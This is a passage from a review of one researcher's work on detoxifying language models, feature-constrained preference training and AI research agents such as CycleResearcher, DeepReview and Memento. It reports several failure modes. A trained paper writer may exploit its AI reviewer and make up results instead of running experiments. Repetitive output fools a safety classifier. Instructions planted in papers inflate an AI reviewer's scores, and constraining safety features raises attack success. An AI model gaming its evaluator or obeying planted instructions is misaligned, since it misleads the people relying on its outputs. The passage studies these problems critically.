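The team was more cautious in its discussion than the word "erase" suggests. It called the mechanism hypothetical, said that DINM reduced toxicity only "to a certain extent", and warned that altering parameters may introduce unknown risks. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that DINM goes further than DPO by making permanent changes, citing the original analysis. The changes are permanent in that they stay in the model's parameters, but the harmful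 knowledge may remain.

### Later tests and alternatives

The original scores understated the repetition problem. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that a safety classifier will usually accept an answer that repeats one word endlessly, since it contains nothing harmful. They called this "pseudo-detoxification" and built a detector for extreme repetition. In a test on 50 SafeEdit items, DINM removed nearly all the unsafe answers but caused severe repetition. Stronger edits made the answers look safer but worsened the repetition.

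That test kept the original work's learning rate, which sets the size of each editing step, for LLaMA2 but used 50 times the original rate for Mistral, so it may overstate the problem for Mistral. The criticism still applies to the original scores, because Wang and colleagues printed examples of Mistral's repetitive answers and marked them as safe. It is unknown what share of those answers a user would accept as a proper refusal.

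Dong and colleagues also found that editing worked less well when they targeted several unsafe behaviours at once, and that how well it worked across languages depended on the model and the method. Both results matter in practice because people attack public chat models in many ways and in many languages.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) reports that DINM also works on a newer model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model gave safe answers 99.40% of the time across the four new situations. The paper also measures whether an edited model still follows harmless instructions, which SafeEdit did not. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

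Another approach adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes, without changing its parameters. *DSCD* (2025) describes one such method, which runs nearly as fast as the unmodified model and takes less time than DINM. It identifies the relevant layers again for each word, whereas DINM selects one layer for the whole text.

### Constraining alignment with sparse features

Yang had a much larger part in the 2025 ICML paper on alignment, as its last author. Yin and colleagues also wanted to change a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest, but they did so during preference training. Their method, Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), starts from pairs of answers to the same request x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It calculates a score for each pair:

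u = (β/|y⁺|)·log P(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|)·log P(y⁻|x) − γ − δ

The first two terms compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. Dividing by the answers' lengths, |y⁺| and |y⁻|, stops the model from gaining an advantage through length alone, and β is a scaling constant. Training increases u, and because the margin γ is the preference the original model already had, the new model has to improve on it.

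The penalty δ, which is the sparse-autoencoder comparison, limits how far the model drifts from the original. It compares the drift on the rejected answer with the drift on the preferred answer but treats the preferred answer's drift as fixed, so in practice it mainly limits changes to how the model handles rejected answers.

The headline gain of about five percentage points is over a model that had no preference training. In tests on the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FPO won up to 55.1% of comparisons against that model and between 50.6% and 54.4% against four rival preference methods. With nine billion parameters, it was about level with the strongest rival, TDPO-2, winning between 49.5% and 50.2%. The paper describes the 17.6% saving over TDPO-2 as computational, but the figure is for graphics-card memory. FPO's main achievement is therefore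 to match TDPO-2 while using less memory.

The method can also target particular features, which can make a model either safer or more dangerous. On two collections of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 30% of the time without the feature constraint. Constraining features linked to harmful content cut the success rate to 5%, while constraining features linked to safety raised it to 80%.

Later work uses sparse features more directly. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes a small add-on that learns from preference data which features to strengthen or weaken. *DSPA* (2026) adjusts features while the model is running, so a user can reverse the change. It also notes that effective steering depends on which features cause a behaviour, and that activation frequency alone does not identify them. FPO's penalty has a related weakness, because it selects the strongest features, which do not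 necessarily drive the behaviour.

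## Building AI systems that carry out and review research

Yang's homepage lists building "AI co-scientists" first among current research interests. It does not define the term, which usually means AI systems that do parts of a scientist's work, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and writing up results. Training and testing such systems requires judging thousands of outputs, more than people can manage. In several of Yang's papers, another language model does the judging, so the results depend heavily on how far its judgements can be trusted.

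### CycleResearcher: one model writes, another scores

Weng and colleagues built CycleResearcher, a model that writes machine-learning papers, and CycleReviewer, a model that scores them. Yang was the last author and one of two corresponding authors, so the project is fairly good evidence of Yang's own research direction.

CycleReviewer learned from Review-5k, a dataset of 4,991 papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference, with more than 16,000 reviewer comments and the reviewers' scores. CycleResearcher learned from Research-14k, which pairs about 13,500 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 with the abstracts of the works they cite. It learned to produce the paper from the cited works. The team then improved it in rounds:

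1. They gave CycleResearcher the reference list of a recent paper, and it wrote three different papers from that list.
2. CycleReviewer simulated several reviewers for each paper, from the harshest to the most generous, and averaged their scores.
3. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
4. The team trained CycleResearcher on these pairs, then started again with new papers from the improved model.

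The training reduces this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(u) − λ·log P(y⁺|x)

Here x is the reference list and y⁺ is the preferred paper. The score u rises as the model favours the preferred paper over the rejected one. It is the score from Yang's sparse-autoencoder paper, with a fixed margin and no penalty for drift. The function σ maps u to a value between 0 and 1. The last term of L, weighted by λ, keeps the probability of the preferred paper high, not just higher than that of the rejected one. Without this term, the model repeated itself and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

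To speed up training, the team had CycleResearcher make up results during this process instead of running experiments. The table gives CycleReviewer's scores from 1 to 10, where 6 is close to acceptance. AI Scientist is an earlier system that prompts commercial language models to do research.

| Papers | Average score | Share accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | (all accepted by the conferences) |
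| 955 preprints by people | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35.13% |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion parameters | 5.38 | 33.64% |
| CycleResearcher, 123 billion parameters | 5.15 | 24.28% |
| AI Scientist (10 papers) | 4.31 | 0% |

Elsewhere, Weng and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 31.07% for the smallest model. That model already averaged a score of 5.12 before any training on CycleReviewer's preferences, so most of its score came from imitating published papers.

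### Whether the scores measure research quality

The team first compared CycleReviewer with human reviewers. For each ICLR paper, they set aside one reviewer's score and used the average of the others as a stand-in for the paper's true quality. Individual reviewers missed that average by 1.16 points and CycleReviewer missed it by 0.92, a reduction of about 21%, although the abstract gives 26.89%. The comparison favours the model because its score is an average of several simulated reviewers, and averages vary less than one person's score. CycleReviewer matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 74.24% of the time, about as often as a single human reviewer (75.40%).

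People wrote all of those papers. CycleResearcher's papers are harder to judge, because its training pushes it towards whatever CycleReviewer rewards, whether or not that makes for good research. When the team generated 100 papers at a time and kept the one CycleReviewer scored highest, the average score rose to 7.02, far above the average for accepted conference papers. Three NLP researchers each read ten papers selected this way and gave them an average of 4.8, compared with 3.6 for AI Scientist's papers. ICLR's reviewers had given that year's submissions an average of 5.54.

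The three experts may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers, but they scored no human-written papers for comparison. Strictness alone is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point gap between their scores and CycleReviewer's. Choosing the best of 100 papers by CycleReviewer's own score also tends to favor papers that it overrates.

Weng and colleagues acknowledged that CycleResearcher could exploit the reviewer, for example through superficial features of its writing. To test for this, they trained a separate reviewer on the held-out part of Review-5k. The average score fell only from 5.36 to 5.29, and they concluded that CycleResearcher had learned genuine research capabilities. The result makes it unlikely that CycleResearcher relied on tricks that work on only one reviewer. But both reviewers started from the same language model and were trained on reviews from the same conference, so they probably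 share weaknesses, and neither could check whether an experiment had taken place. The scores mainly show that the papers resemble typical machine-learning preprints.

The team produced one paper with real experiments. CycleResearcher planned six groups of experiments on how neural networks generalise, and an OpenAI model wrote the code. The work cost about $20 and took about six hours on one graphics processor. Yang, Zhu, Weng and others returned to the missing step of implementing experiments in a June 2025 paper, *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*.

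### Safeguards against misuse

Anyone who downloads the models must state their institution and intended use, and publishers can ask whether a particular author has had access. The models' output carries a watermark and a disclosure statement. The team also used Fast-DetectGPT, the detector Yang had helped develop, to distinguish the models' papers from human ones, with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. That test used text straight from the models, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector works on papers that a person has rewritten.

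The rules on peer review are inconsistent. One appendix bans using the models in real peer review, while another recommends a way for major conferences to use CycleReviewer's scores to flag doubtful decisions.

### DeepReview: a reviewer that checks its work

CycleReviewer has trouble judging whether an idea is new because it does not look anything up. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, DeepReviewer, to work in stages. Yang was a middle author. In its most thorough mode, DeepReviewer searches for related papers and uses the most relevant ones to assess novelty. It then writes reviews from several viewpoints and checks the criticisms against evidence in the paper. Its training data combined real reviews of 13,378 ICLR papers with intermediate steps written by other language models.

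DeepReviewer predicted human scores better than CycleReviewer. Its mean squared error on ICLR 2024 papers was 1.31, against 2.49 for a 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer. Its accept-or-reject decisions were less impressive, with 64% correct for 2024 and 69% for 2025. ICLR accepted 31.1% of the papers in the 2025 test set, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right 69% of the time. DeepReviewer's scores were still somewhat informative, since it ranked pairs of 2025 papers in the right order 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

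On ICLR 2024 papers, DeepReviewer's written reviews won 88.21% of comparisons with those by OpenAI's o1 and 80.20% with those by DeepSeek-R1. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, judged the comparisons. DeepReviewer's advantage was mainly in depth and constructive advice. On technical accuracy, it won only 25% of comparisons with o1, lost 12% and tied the rest.

Zhu and colleagues defended the objectivity of their judge, a Gemini model, by noting that it preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to its own by 59% to 26%. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the same model wrote some of the analysis in DeepReviewer's training data, so the judge may have favoured a style that DeepReviewer learned from it.

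The team got a more convincing result when it planted instructions in papers to raise their scores. DeepReviewer's average rating rose by 0.31 points, while Gemini's rose by 4.26, from 4.23 to 8.49. Zhu and colleagues presented the system as an aid to human reviewers and said it should not replace them.

### Memento: learning from stored attempts

A research agent uses a language model and tools to plan and carry out the steps of a research task. Retraining the model whenever the agent gains experience takes a lot of computation. In a paper whose last two authors were Yang and Jun Wang, Zhou and colleagues left the language models unchanged and stored the agent's past attempts in a case bank.

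Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of 40 papers and asks how many of them journals later retracted. Memento would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. It converts the request into a vector and retrieves the four most similar past tasks. Each stored case contains a task, the plan for it and whether the plan succeeded.
2. The planner, GPT-4.1, reads the request and the four cases. It splits the work into subtasks: read the spreadsheet, search for retraction notices and count the matches.
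3. The executor, a second language model, does the subtasks one at a time. It chooses tools such as a file reader or a search engine and records the results.
4. The planner reads the results. If a search has failed, it writes a new plan. Otherwise it returns the answer.
5. Memento stores the request and the plan, with a 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong.

The last step needs someone to know the right answer. Benchmarks supply one, but new research questions usually do not.

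A second version of Memento learns which cases are useful. A small network estimates Q, the probability that a given case will help with a given task, and training reduces this loss:

−r·log Q − (1 − r)·log(1 − Q)

Here r is the stored 1 or 0. If the attempt succeeded, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61.

The evidence for the case bank is mixed. Across seven question-answering datasets, Memento got 80.4% of answers right with it and 72.2% without it, as graded by another language model. Cases from four of the datasets also improved results on the other three, which were out-of-distribution, by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. But most of the improvement over five rounds of learning must come from something else, because accuracy rose from 78.65% to 84.47% even without the case bank, compared with a rise from 80.46% to 85.44% for the version that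 learned which cases to use.

The team also tested Memento on GAIA, a benchmark of about 450 questions that each have one correct answer but may take dozens of steps with tools to solve. Memento scored 87.88% on the public questions, the top result on the leaderboard in June 2025. That figure counts a question as solved if any of three tries succeeded, and the agent stored its attempts between tries. With a single try, the same two models scored 70.91%. On the private test questions, Memento scored 79.40% and came fourth.

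When o3, a model that reasons at length, replaced GPT-4.1 as the planner, the single-try score fell to 63.03%. This was because o3 often skipped the plan and answered directly, or wrote plans so wordy that they misled the executor.

### ResearStudio: pausing and correcting an agent

Memento's planner can revise its own plan, but a user may spot a mistake it misses. In *ResearStudio*, Yang and Weng (2025) built an agent that writes its plan to a file the user can see and edit. Pressing pause stops all calls to the language models. The user can then rewrite the plan, correct the agent's code or data, or run commands, and let the agent continue. In the retraction example, a user who saw the agent counting corrections as retractions could fix the plan before the agent had checked all 40 papers.

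Yang and Weng tested the agent only on GAIA, and only without human help. They reported an average of 70.91% in the text but 69.70% in the table. The 70.91% average and the scores for the two harder levels match Memento's single-try scores, and the table's entry for ResearStudio cites the Memento paper. The two projects probably share an engine, so the result may not be a separate test.

They also called the score state of the art, but in their own table it only ties with that of a rival, A-World. The June 2025 leaderboard had four systems besides Memento above 77%, though some of them may have had several tries.

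Yang and Weng concluded from these results that strong autonomous performance and human control can coexist. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that an agent with these controls can still score well when nobody uses them. They ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people catch errors in time or whether their changes improve the answers. They acknowledged that they had not measured the benefit of human involvement and planned to study it. They also warned that watching an agent continuously is tiring and takes expertise, and that they had not tested the system's safety measures against deliberate attacks.

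### CreativeBench: correct and different

A co-scientist should also produce new ideas, which are harder to score than answers to factual questions. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), on which Yang is last and corresponding author, uses programming problems because running a program shows whether it passes a set of tests. Of the 1,859 problems, 1,308 require combining ideas from different areas. The other 551 forbid the obvious method, and some also forbid the next most obvious ones.

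The creativity score multiplies quality by novelty for each answer and then averages the results. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty measures how far the program differs from a reference solution:

novelty = (1 − similarity of meaning) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common)

The similarity of meaning comes from a model that converts code into vectors. Here is an example with invented numbers:

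| Program | Similarity of meaning | Shared sequences | Novelty | Passes tests? | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewrite of the reference | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Different algorithm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.10 | Yes | 1.10 |
| Unusual but broken | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.60 | No | 0 |

The average creativity is 0.43. Multiplying average quality by average novelty would give 0.64, because the broken program would then get credit for being unusual. On a sample of answers, the automatic rankings agreed fairly well with human experts' rankings (a correlation of 0.78).

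Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models solved more problems, but the novelty of their answers fell or levelled off. The team called this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggested that larger models converge more strongly on the most common patterns in their training data. Overall creativity scores still rose, because the gain in correctness outweighed the loss of novelty.

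The average novelty figures include failed programs, so part of the fall in novelty could come from larger models producing fewer strange, broken answers. Dividing a model's creativity score by its pass rate gives the novelty of its correct answers alone. On the combination problems, this is 1.82 for a small Qwen model and 1.40 for the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fits the team's finding. On the problems with forbidden methods, the figures are 0.36 and 0.72, so the more accurate model's correct answers were more novel. This is only a rough check, because the two models come from different families and solved different problems, but the pattern may not hold for every kind of task.

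### The 2025 results in late 2026

The GAIA scores from 2025 came from models several generations behind those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what research agents can do today.

Stronger agents still need someone to check their work, and checking is easier in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it is interesting. Machine-learning papers like those CycleResearcher generates depend on experiments, and a reviewer's score is not very informative until someone has run the experiments and interpreted the results.
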